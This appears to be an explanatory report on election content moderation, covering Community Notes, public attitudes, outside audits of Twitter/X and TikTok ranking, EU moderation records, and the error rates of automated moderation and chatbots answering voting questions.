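This is fairly good evidence that removing many prolific accounts reduces misinformation on the platform that removes them. It is weaker evidence that the removals protected an election, because Twitter removed the accounts only after the attack. Facebook stopped demoting fraud claims on 30 November and resumed on 6 January, so nobody can tell whether continuing through December would have made the attack smaller.

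### Labels and crowd-written notes

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) summarises earlier research in which warning labels usually made people less likely to believe or share misinformation, though sometimes only modestly. Facebook's labels, and Twitter's before Elon Musk bought it, had less effect on Republicans. A mistaken label can also make people trust accurate material less. A genuine tally sheet that was wrongly labelled would therefore remain visible but lose some of its value as evidence.

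X (formerly Twitter) relies on Community Notes, which volunteers write and rate. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Users generally prefer these notes to simple misinformation flags because the notes explain what is wrong, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

Community Notes seem to work once they appear. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that attaching a note to a false post reduced engagement with it and slowed its spread. Users were also 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note had stayed private, according to the University of Rochester. Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant fall in engagement with misleading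 posts after X introduced the system. These findings are compatible because notes can reduce engagement with the posts that get them but appear after most people have seen those posts.

Only about 11.5% of proposed Community Notes get enough agreement to appear, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). Some of the rest are presumably bad notes. But the need for agreement is a particular problem in elections, when people on opposite sides agree least. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that the system is weakest on the most divisive material for this reason. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, reported that misleading election posts by Musk rarely if ever carried notes, and gave the same explanation (CCDH, 2024).

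Crowd-written notes take the decision away from the company, but a small group can still manipulate them. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), between 5% and 20% of raters acting in bad faith were enough to keep chosen notes from appearing, even when the notes were accurate. This would hide the correction while leaving the false claim up. Notes also don't seem to make corrected users post less misleading content afterward (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

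### What the public accepts

Most Americans support removing false election claims when a survey tells them that the claims are false. In a late 2021 survey reported in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), 2,564 people each judged 16 invented cases about election denial, Holocaust denial, vaccines and climate change. The cases varied in details such as how many followers the person had, whether they had posted false claims before, and what happened as a result.

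Respondents chose to remove the posts in 69% of the election cases. They chose to suspend the author's account in 49% of cases and to issue a warning in another 31%. Across all topics, a repeat offence made suspension 17 percentage points more likely but removal only 4 points more likely.

In the election cases, respondents were also more willing to act if the posts had led to a violent demonstration with five deaths than if they had no consequences. A peaceful demonstration made no difference. Respondents apparently did not consider peaceful protest a harm that justified removing the claims behind it.

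Democrats removed most of the election posts, while Republicans were almost evenly split. Beliefs about the facts explain only part of that gap. Only 32% of Republicans rejected the statement that the election had been stolen, compared with 84% of Democrats, but a gap remained among people who rejected it. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* similarly found that Republicans tended to oppose removal, and to see it as censorship, even when they agreed that a post was inaccurate. On hate speech, however, *Illusory interparty disagreement*, based on a survey of 3,357 people in December 2023, found that Democrats and Republicans agreed on which posts to remove but did not realise it.

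These surveys leave out the hardest part of moderation. Kozyreva and colleagues told respondents that the posts were false or misleading and what harm had followed, but a moderator on election night may know neither. People who approve of removing a known falsehood may not approve of letting a company decide what is false. When the researchers asked respondents to choose between protecting free expression and preventing disinformation, 47% chose free expression.

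### Whether narrow rules would be enough

A platform could remove only false voting instructions and threats. It would then rarely have to decide whether an election was honest, the decision where a mistake would do the most harm to accountability.

| Post | Covered by narrow rules? | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong polling date or invented voting requirement | Yes | Published election rules, within minutes |
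| Claim that Sharpie pens invalidate ballots | Yes, as advice about pens | The local election office, usually the same day |
| Claim that staff handed out Sharpies in order to cheat | No | An investigation |
| Threat against a poll worker | Yes | Usually the post itself |
| Claim that officials falsified the count | No | A recount, audit or court case, often over weeks |

These rules would keep most of the benefit for voters, because false instructions are quick to check and the harm they do is hard to remedy later. They would also remove many threats, though not the accusations that provoke them. A rule against threats would have covered messages telling Ruby Freeman that she deserved to die, but not the video that prompted them. A platform could also remove unproven accusations against named poll workers, but that rule would remove a true but still unproven report naming an official who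 had altered a tally sheet.

Narrow rules would do much less to limit false claims that an election was stolen. Facebook's rules on fraud claims were roughly this narrow until 5 November 2020. According to *Broken Code*, Samidh Chakrabarti, who led its civic integrity team, had argued for a broader policy before the vote. He saw little difference between telling people that their votes would not be counted and telling them that their votes would not be counted accurately. Either claim may persuade someone not to vote, but a platform can disprove the first from published rules, while the second may turn out to be true. YouTube nevertheless banned false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election from December 2020 until June 2023.

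The evidence for going beyond narrow rules is strongest after courts and recounts have rejected a claim. By mid-December 2020, most of the lawsuits had failed and Georgia had finished its counts, so a rule against those specific allegations would have carried little risk of hiding real fraud. Facebook instead demoted fraud claims in general during November, while officials were still checking the results, and had stopped by the time most of the claims were resolved.

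Platforms could also limit how fast everything spreads around an election without judging any claim. A cap on group invitations, for example, is easy to announce in advance and applies to both parties. Facebook introduced a limit of 100 invitations three weeks before the first Stop the Steal group appeared, but the group still passed 360,000 members in about a day. Because 0.3% of the members had brought in 30% of the rest, a stricter cap might have worked better, but it would equally have slowed people organising against a count that was false.

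## Outside audits of ranking and moderation during elections

A platform's power to suppress political material would be less dangerous if outsiders could reliably detect its misuse. An audit is a systematic test of a platform's behaviour by someone outside the company. Most auditors cannot see the company's internal data, so they rely on four indirect methods.

| Method | What auditors do | Main weak point |
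|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Run automated accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them | The accounts behave more simply than people do, and platforms try to shut them down |
| Donated data | Ask volunteers to share what appears in their own feeds | Volunteers may differ from other users, and their past clicks have already shaped their feeds |
| Expected and actual reach | Estimate how many views a post should get, for example from its author's following, and compare that with the real number | A shortfall may only mean that people were not interested |
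| Company disclosures | Analyse the records that platforms publish about their own moderation | The company decides what to record and how to describe it |

Coverage is uneven too. Most audits concern a few platforms, Western countries and English-language material, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026).

### Twitter during the 2022 midterms

For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues ran 20 test accounts on Twitter around the US midterm elections of November 2022. Half the accounts started by following one Democratic candidate in a close Senate race, and half by following one Republican. Each then followed 12 more accounts a day, either from Twitter's suggestions or from users retweeted by the accounts it already followed. From 2 to 25 November, each account logged in every morning and evening and recorded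 the first 50 posts in its algorithmic feed and the first 50 in its chronological feed. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, and the other 18 collected 90,544 posts.

Because the researchers recorded both feeds from each account in the same session, they could separate the effect of ranking from that of whom the account followed. They scored each post's author from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. Ranking moved the average score about 0.12 to the right, whereas following mostly right-leaning accounts instead of mostly left-leaning ones moved it by 1.54. Ranking also cut the share of election posts shown to left-leaning accounts from 30.5% to 24.9%, with no detectable change for the others.

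Whether ranking improved the quality of information depends on the measure. Right-leaning accounts saw at least one link to an unreliable site in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27.1% of algorithmic ones. However, the algorithm cut links of every kind, from about 21 per 100 posts to fewer than four. The share of links leading to unreliable sites rose from 11% to 20% for politically neutral accounts and hardly changed for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts also saw election rumours in 28% of algorithmic sessions, twice as often as in chronological ones.

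The cut in links probably matters most for accountability, because newspaper investigations usually appear in feeds as links. It also fits the loss of news that Gauthier and colleagues later measured in X's algorithmic feed.

The test accounts never liked, shared or posted anything, so differences in engagement could not affect the comparison. But real users' reactions to posts change what the algorithm shows them, which could strengthen or weaken any tilt.

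### Who gained visibility before Twitter became X

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Twitter feeds of 806 Americans from February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. It compared each person's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed they would have seen at the time. Left-leaning volunteers outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than three to one, so the researchers also matched 188 people from each side.

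Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones did, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. In the matched sample, Musk's posts appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones. Six major news organisations, including the Associated Press and Fox News, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of them was in the top ten in the algorithmic feeds.

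The right-leaning gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, its type of verification, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. They conclude that the algorithm probably boosted accounts because of their behaviour and Musk's attention, not their politics as such. But Musk's attention is hard to treat as politically neutral. If an owner mostly promotes one side, that side gains an advantage, and controlling for the owner's attention removes that advantage from the results.

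The randomised X study also found a conservative tilt in the summer of 2023. Efstratiou and colleagues report that Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among people who did not follow them. Even the feeds of test accounts that followed nobody skewed slightly to the right, according to Duskin and colleagues.

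### TikTok before the change of ownership

Ranking has more influence on TikTok, where the main feed is almost entirely recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts each week from late April to early November 2024, using 21 phones with false locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 attempts, 323 succeeded.

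Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material favouring the other side than Republican accounts did. Most of that second gap came from videos criticising an account's own party, which appeared at a rate of 14.2% for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican ones. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both.

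The popularity of Republican videos does not seem to fully explain the skew. The researchers built 48 models that predicted recommendations from public figures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the real skew was much larger than the models predicted. But TikTok also uses data that outsiders cannot see. The channels used on the accounts' first day may also have differed in more than party, since eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators. TikTok's recommendations may therefore have been based partly on the type of video rather than its party.

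Ibrahim and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the skew. They also could not check whether the skew outlasted the election, because TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November, which ended the data collection.

### TikTok under its new owners

On 22 January 2026, a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US service. One of them was Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that the app was hiding videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis.

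Eight academics tested these complaints in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked more than 100,000 videos by keyword, including non-political words such as "recipe" and "oscar". Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, when TikTok reported a server outage, and recovered about a day later. Because non-political posts fell too, the outage is a better explanation than political censorship.

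The eight academics warn that TikTok could have hidden a small number of posts without visibly changing the totals. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight, says in NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that subtle changes to the algorithm are "nearly impossible to detect" without more data.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, collected more detailed data from 3 to 28 April 2026. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of arguments about Trump, Israel and the Palestinians, and immigration enforcement, though too few posted about immigration to support a conclusion. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour and divided them by each account's number of followers.

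This produced 556,946 readings, but they were not independent, because a video's view count barely changes from one hour to the next. Treating them as independent made the gap between the pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian sides look overwhelming, with odds against chance of more than 10<sup>140</sup> to one. When the researchers compared accounts instead of readings, they found no significant gap on any subject.

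They then assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real political difference could exist. The method that counted every reading still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, versus about 4% for the method that compared accounts. The actual pro-Palestinian and pro-Israel accounts also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and posted mostly in Arabic.

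The result rules out only fairly large effects, because it rests on 31 accounts for the Trump comparison and 25 for the one on Israel and the Palestinians. Under equal treatment, a randomly chosen account from one side would get more views per follower than a randomly chosen account from the other about half the time. The data rule out a rate above about three-quarters for either side, but a smaller advantage remains possible. The view counts were also worldwide totals, which would partly hide any suppression limited to American viewers.

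Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view than opposing videos. Ibrahim and Girmay think this is more consistent with a more engaged audience than with suppression, though they accept that it doesn't rule suppression out. If TikTok's ranking rewards reactions, those videos might have deserved more views than they got.

### European moderation records

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these records from eight platforms between 1 March and 31 October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June.

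If the companies had stepped up enforcement for the vote, the records should show more actions or shorter delays. Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change overall, although most platforms' numbers grew slightly faster in the weeks after polling. They could link only one of the eight sharpest peaks to the election. That peak came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments, posted about six weeks earlier, that it labelled as harmful to elections or civic debate.

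Several companies told regulators they had introduced special measures for the election. Either those measures had little effect on the number of decisions, or the database does not capture them.

Much is missing from the records. In the last 100 days of the period, platforms gave the reason for an average of 41% of their decisions as "scope of platform service", a catch-all that covers everything from age limits to banned goods. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn left every optional field blank. Some entries are plainly wrong, including about 12,000 that record TikTok moderating a video before its author posted it. X reported making 99% of its decisions manually and with no delay, which is hard to believe.

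Even accurate records would be incomplete. Platforms need not record ordinary ranking changes or preventive steps that never lead to a decision about a particular post. The records also omit the posts themselves, so outsiders cannot check whether a removed photograph was genuine. The platforms filed about 6.4 million records a day, so removing 100 copies of a real tally sheet would not visibly change the total.

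### Why unequal treatment is hard to prove

American conservatives have often complained that platforms punish them more, and Twitter did so in 2020. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during that year's presidential election. They found that Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend Trump's supporters as Biden's, but that Trump's supporters also shared far more links to untrustworthy sites, even when an all-Republican panel judged the sites.

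Auditors can conclude little from the number of suspensions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two political sides each have 1,000 accounts on a platform that bans sharing hoaxes. The rule is broken by 200 accounts on side A and 50 on side B.

| Enforcement | Suspended on side A | Suspended on side B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 40% of rule-breakers on each side | 80 | 20 |
| Harsher on A: 50% of A's rule-breakers, 20% of B's | 100 | 10 |
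| Harsher on B: 30% of A's rule-breakers, 60% of B's | 60 | 30 |

Side A has more suspensions in every row, including the one where the platform is twice as strict with side B. To determine which row describes a real platform, an auditor must know how many accounts on each side broke the rule, and counting them requires a standard of falsehood that both sides accept.

X's Community Notes come closer to such a standard, because each note needs support from people who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the notes, which were decided on without professional fact-checkers, flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones for being misleading.

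These studies show that a neutral rule could have produced the gap in suspensions, but not that Twitter applied its rules neutrally. The choice of rule can also favour one side. After an election, the loser's supporters will probably post most of the fraud allegations, true or false. A rule that demotes all such allegations will therefore mainly affect their posts, even if the platform applies it evenly.

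### No bias, or bias in an unexpected direction

In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, a review for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Macpherson (2025) examined eight years of research and found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more because of their politics. One of the studies found that YouTube was more likely to remove comments under right-leaning videos, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared videos with similar levels of misinformation, extreme content and audience reaction. In another audit, which Ibrahim and Girmay cite, researchers repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that looked automated.

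When auditors find a political tilt, its direction varies. Yasir Zaki, one of the TikTok auditors, says in *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 U.S. presidential race, study finds* that an earlier study of YouTube had found a left-leaning bias in the United States. But according to Macpherson, a 2022 Brookings study found that YouTube nudged everybody moderately to the right.

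Twitter's researchers reported in 2021 that its algorithm gave the mainstream right more reach than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. At the time, critics were accusing the company of silencing conservatives. The finding and the accusation could both be true, because suspensions and ranking are separate systems. A platform can remove more accounts from one side while giving that side's remaining accounts extra reach.

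### Detecting the brief suppression of one true story

All these audits compared large groups of posts or accounts, mostly over weeks or months. If a platform demoted a single post, such as a poll worker's photograph of a tally sheet, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., the test accounts of Duskin and colleagues would have missed it because they logged in before 9 a.m. and after 6 p.m.

Auditors would have to start recording feeds before anyone suspected suppression, because nobody can see afterward what another person's feed contained. They would need to record the feeds at least every hour and keep a separate copy of the photograph with the time it was posted. They would also have to establish that the photograph was genuine, since hiding a forgery is different from hiding a real photograph.

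The panel of users would have to be large. If normal ranking would show the photograph to 1% of users, about eight people in a panel of 806 would see it. Halving its reach would cut that to about four, but even under normal ranking, four or fewer would see it roughly one time in ten by chance. In a panel of 8,000, the drop would be from 80 people to 40, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. For a local election, all 8,000 would have to live in the area where the story would normally spread.

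Even then, auditors would have to know that 1% was the right figure to expect. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend adjusting for account size, post age and language, and committing to a method of analysis in advance. Their comparison of accounts would not work here because there is only one story from one witness. Auditors could compare the photograph with similar posts from the same hours, or with its spread on other platforms, but some posts get little attention for no obvious reason.

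An auditor could answer the question much more directly with the company's internal logs. A useful log would contain the photograph's ranking score over time, any penalty that lowered it, and the person or program that applied the penalty. If the company had kept the log and not altered it, the auditor could identify a demotion that lasted only an hour, without a panel.

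## Error rates of AI moderation and chatbots on election material

Companies increasingly leave removal decisions to programs. These programs can hide true evidence without anyone at the company wanting them to, so their error rates matter even when the owner is politically neutral.

### One post in an automated system

Suppose a poll worker posts a photograph of a signed tally sheet with the caption "We counted 412 votes for Ruiz. The official website says 212." Companies' moderation systems differ, but a typical one has five stages.

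1. **Matching.** The software turns the image into a short string of numbers, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images the company has already banned. Cropping or compressing an image barely changes its hash, so the software also catches altered copies.
2. **Classifier score.** A classifier gives the post a score of, say, 0.82 for false election information. The score measures how closely the post resembles earlier posts that reviewers put in that category.
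3. **Reading the rules.** A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives the company's written rule along with the caption and the image. It returns a verdict and a reason. A classifier needs many new examples to learn a changed rule, but a language model can apply the new wording at once.
4. **Action threshold.** The company might delete posts that score above 0.95, demote those between 0.7 and 0.95 until someone reviews them, and leave the rest alone. Lower thresholds catch more false claims and more true ones.
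5. **Appeal.** The poll worker can ask for another review, by a person or by software. If the same model reads the same post again, it will probably make the same mistake.

Moderation errors spread furthest when software matches posts against a bank of banned images. Meta once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its bank, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. The Oversight Board found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet the image had stayed in the bank.

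A language model can easily detect that the caption alleges fraud. Whether the allegation is true depends on how many ballots for Ruiz are in the box, and the post does not include that number.

Web search helps a model check old claims, such as the one about Sharpie pens, because election offices have already answered them. For a new allegation based on a photograph that contradicts one polling station's official total, that total may be the only published figure. A model that treats official totals as the truth will therefore classify every genuine exposure of a falsified count as false. It can still check whether the image appeared in an earlier election or shows signs of editing. Those checks catch careless forgeries, but a photograph that passes them may be fake.

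In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots leading questions containing false or misleading claims about elections in ten American states. The chatbots refuted 91% of the claims in English. They did best on well-known allegations about past elections and worse on vaguer concerns such as ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's completed ballots. The researchers think the difference comes from the amount of fact-checking available, and warn that the results may not hold for new or very local claims.

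The 91% is also weak evidence of how the chatbots handle true allegations, because the test was designed around misleading ones. A chatbot that denied every allegation of fraud would have scored 100%. Five of the six chatbots failed to refute the premise of a question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, and their hesitation may have been partly justified. The state's election board threw out a 2018 congressional result because a Republican operative's team had illegally collected absentee ballots.

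### Meta's move to language models

Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026 (cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). Meta aims to automate at least 90% of reviews for some categories of violation by the end of the year.

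Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. That is a real improvement if it holds, but the figures do not separate wrongful removals from missed violations or show whether the models do as well on election material. The early results in Meta's announcement concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. A reviewer can often identify these from the post or the account's history, but can seldom check an allegation about a vote count that way.

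Some employees have warned that the change is happening too fast and with too little oversight. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that also ran the chatbot test, reported that platforms had disclosed little about how they test automated and crowdsourced moderation. Wallace quotes it as saying that relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition". That autumn Meta blamed technical errors for restrictions on a Brazilian presidential campaign and on No Kings, an American protest coalition.

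Meta says people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. It does not promise this for appeals over a single post, which may be the only kind of appeal available to a witness who posted one photograph.

### What Meta's accuracy figure measures

Meta publishes one overall measure of wrongful removals, called precision, which *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of removed posts that broke Meta's rules. Meta estimates it by having people label a sample of removals. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one in 11 or 12 removed posts was therefore a false positive, meaning it did not break the rules.

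The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the system removes. Suppose a platform carries a million posts and removes 10,000, 900 of them by mistake. Its precision, the share of removals that were correct, is 91%, and its false-positive rate is about 0.09%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for that quarter. About one removal in ten was wrong, but fewer than one post in 1,000 was wrongly removed. On a service with hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that limit would still allow 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

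Neither average shows how the platform treats a small class of posts. If 100 of the million posts are genuine evidence of electoral wrongdoing and 50 of them are among the 900 mistakes, the platform has removed half of that evidence, even though its precision is still 91%. An election authority would need a separate figure for fraud allegations, broken down by language and region.

Meta's reviewers also judge each removal against the company's own rules. If a rule banned unproven accusations against election staff, removing a true but unproven accusation would count as correct. Precision can therefore rise while voters lose more true information.

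### Counting the true reports

Suppose 10,000 posts allege fraud after an election, of which 9,800 are false and 200 are true. A filter removes 95% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones.

| | Before the filter | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 9,800 | 9,310 | 490 |
| True reports | 200 | 20 | 180 |

True reports rise from 2% of the total to 27%, so journalists can find real fraud much more easily. The filter's precision is 99.8%, far better than Meta's overall figure. But it has wrongly removed the posts of 20 witnesses. Reducing those mistakes by 13%, the improvement Meta claims over human reviewers, would save two or three of those posts.

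The harm depends on which reports disappear, as with the tally sheets removed from a single district. Suppose three people report the same fraud and the filter wrongly removes one report in ten. If its mistakes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three reports is one in 1,000. But witnesses to one fraud often photograph the same form and use the same local words. If the filter wrongly removes one of their posts, it will probably remove the others too, so the chance of losing all three could be close to one in ten.

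If appeals were filed for half of the 20 posts and 80% of those appeals succeeded, the platform would restore eight posts. It would have to do so before the legal deadline for challenging the count.

### Ten platforms with one classifier

Witnesses can also post on several platforms. Suppose one has a video of officials altering a vote count and uploads it to ten platforms, each with a 10% chance of wrongly removing it. If the platforms' errors are independent, the chance that all ten remove it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same classifier with the same threshold, they make the same decision, and the chance is one in ten.

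An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose a shared fault has a 5% chance of removing the video everywhere, and otherwise each platform has an independent 5.3% chance of removing it. Each platform still has an error rate of about 10%.

| How the errors arise | Chance that a given platform removes the video | Chance that all ten remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
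| About half from a shared fault | 10% | 5% |
| All from one shared classifier | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who measured each platform separately would find the same error rate in all three cases, and could distinguish the cases only by testing the same posts on every platform.

Sharing a classifier also reduces the chance that at least one of the ten platforms removes the video, from 65% with independent errors to 10%. A shared system can also stop a violent video everywhere at once. Large platforms already exchange hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, though each member decides what to remove.

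A single fault can have wide effects even within one company. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta did not say which posts the bug affected. On election night, even a short fault could cover the hours when witnesses are posting their photographs.

### How often models disagree

Tests of different models suggest that their errors are correlated but not identical. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million invented sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often differed on whether the same sentence was hate speech, and the size of the difference varied by group. This is unfair to users, who cannot predict what a platform will allow, but it also means that another system may allow a post that one removes.

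*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on questions with known answers. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so using several suppliers gives less protection than it would if their models made errors independently.

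The 2026 chatbot test found both wide differences between models and shared errors, though it measured answers to voters' questions, not moderation decisions. In North Carolina, the share of complete and accurate answers ranged from 27% for the worst model to 87% for the best. In Arizona the models were much closer together, and five of the six gave the same outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a ballot. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the Arizona result to a lack of current information that the models could easily find. Such information is also lacking for a new allegation about a local vote count, so different companies' models may fail together there too.

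### The loss of war-crimes evidence

No one has measured how much true evidence of electoral wrongdoing automated moderation removes. The nearest documented precedent is YouTube's removal of videos that recorded war crimes. In 2017 YouTube expanded its use of machine learning to find extremist videos, and the software also removed many videos that activists and monitoring groups had uploaded to document attacks in Syria. YouTube restored some after complaints.

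The mistake with execution videos resembles the one with tally sheets. An armed group and a witness may post the same video, one to celebrate the killing and the other to expose it. Software that detects executions will pick up both posts, and the purpose may be clear only from the uploader's history or a line of Arabic below the video. Such videos can be important evidence. The International Criminal Court's August 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied heavily on videos circulating on social media.

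For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online material that its reports had cited since 2007 as evidence of abuses, and found that 619, or 11%, were no longer available. This is not a false-positive rate, because some of the people who posted the material may have deleted it themselves, and some of it probably broke rules against graphic violence. The figure also leaves out anything that software removed before an investigator saw it, which may be the more serious loss.

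Tally sheets contain no gore, so the classifiers that removed the Syrian videos would not flag them. But an election leaves much less time to recover material removed by mistake. War-crimes investigators can spend years finding another copy or asking a platform for the original, while a candidate who wants a recount may have a week. Groups such as the Syrian Archive preserved many videos by copying them soon after they appeared, and witnesses to a count would need someone to copy their posts within hours.

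### Chatbots as a source of election information

About half of American adults use AI chatbots and 60% read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary with the question asked. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports that 15% of registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. By October, two in five Americans in another survey said they had used AI to look up election information (Schaul and Duncan, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, 2026). The higher figure may include people who only checked a polling date.

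Chatbots have become more accurate. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that expert testers judged half of the answers from five leading models inaccurate in January 2024. States United, an American group that works on election administration, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers in autumn 2025. When it retested both in early 2026, mostly on three states, it found no factual errors.

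Chatbots still make many errors on harder questions. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In June 2026, 12% of the English answers to ordinary voting questions were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Accuracy ranged from 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Across all models, the share of complete and accurate answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, mainly because the Spanish answers omitted more.

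In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news on subjects such as politics, health care and foreign affairs. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That rate is not directly comparable with the 12% in the ISD test, which covers only practical questions about voting.

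Wrong answers about voting rules could cause people to lose their votes. Each of the six models in the ISD test produced an answer in at least one language stating that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot solely because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Voters who believed this might assume that a ballot they had already sent would not count. Arizona voters who trusted the outdated deadline would have thought they had five business days after the election, when they had only five calendar days.

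Questions about a particular address are harder still. Schaul and Duncan analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and when they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Some errors came from other AI-written material. ChatGPT, for example, put a Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on a small website written largely by AI. If several chatbots use the same site, they can repeat the same mistake, and a voter who compares them may take their agreement as confirmation.

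### Refusals and omissions

Developers can avoid many errors by having a chatbot refuse election questions. For a question such as the date of an election, a refusal is safer than a wrong answer. When the Utah broadcaster KSL asked chatbots in 2024 for the date of the state's next election, Google's Gemini referred it to Google Search and Claude returned an error message. Snapchat's chatbot gave a date two days before the general election and omitted a primary in June.

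*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had begun to answer more election questions by the 2026 midterms. In the ISD test, nearly all the English responses about voting gave some kind of answer, so outright refusals must have been rare.

In early February 2026, during the States United test, Google temporarily replaced its summaries of about 225 words with a nine-word line and a list of links for many election searches. Google still showed sources, and the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. But the longer summaries had mentioned a state's official election website 55.6% of the time, and the new format had no text in which to recommend one. Spot checks suggested that searches on other subjects still returned full summaries.

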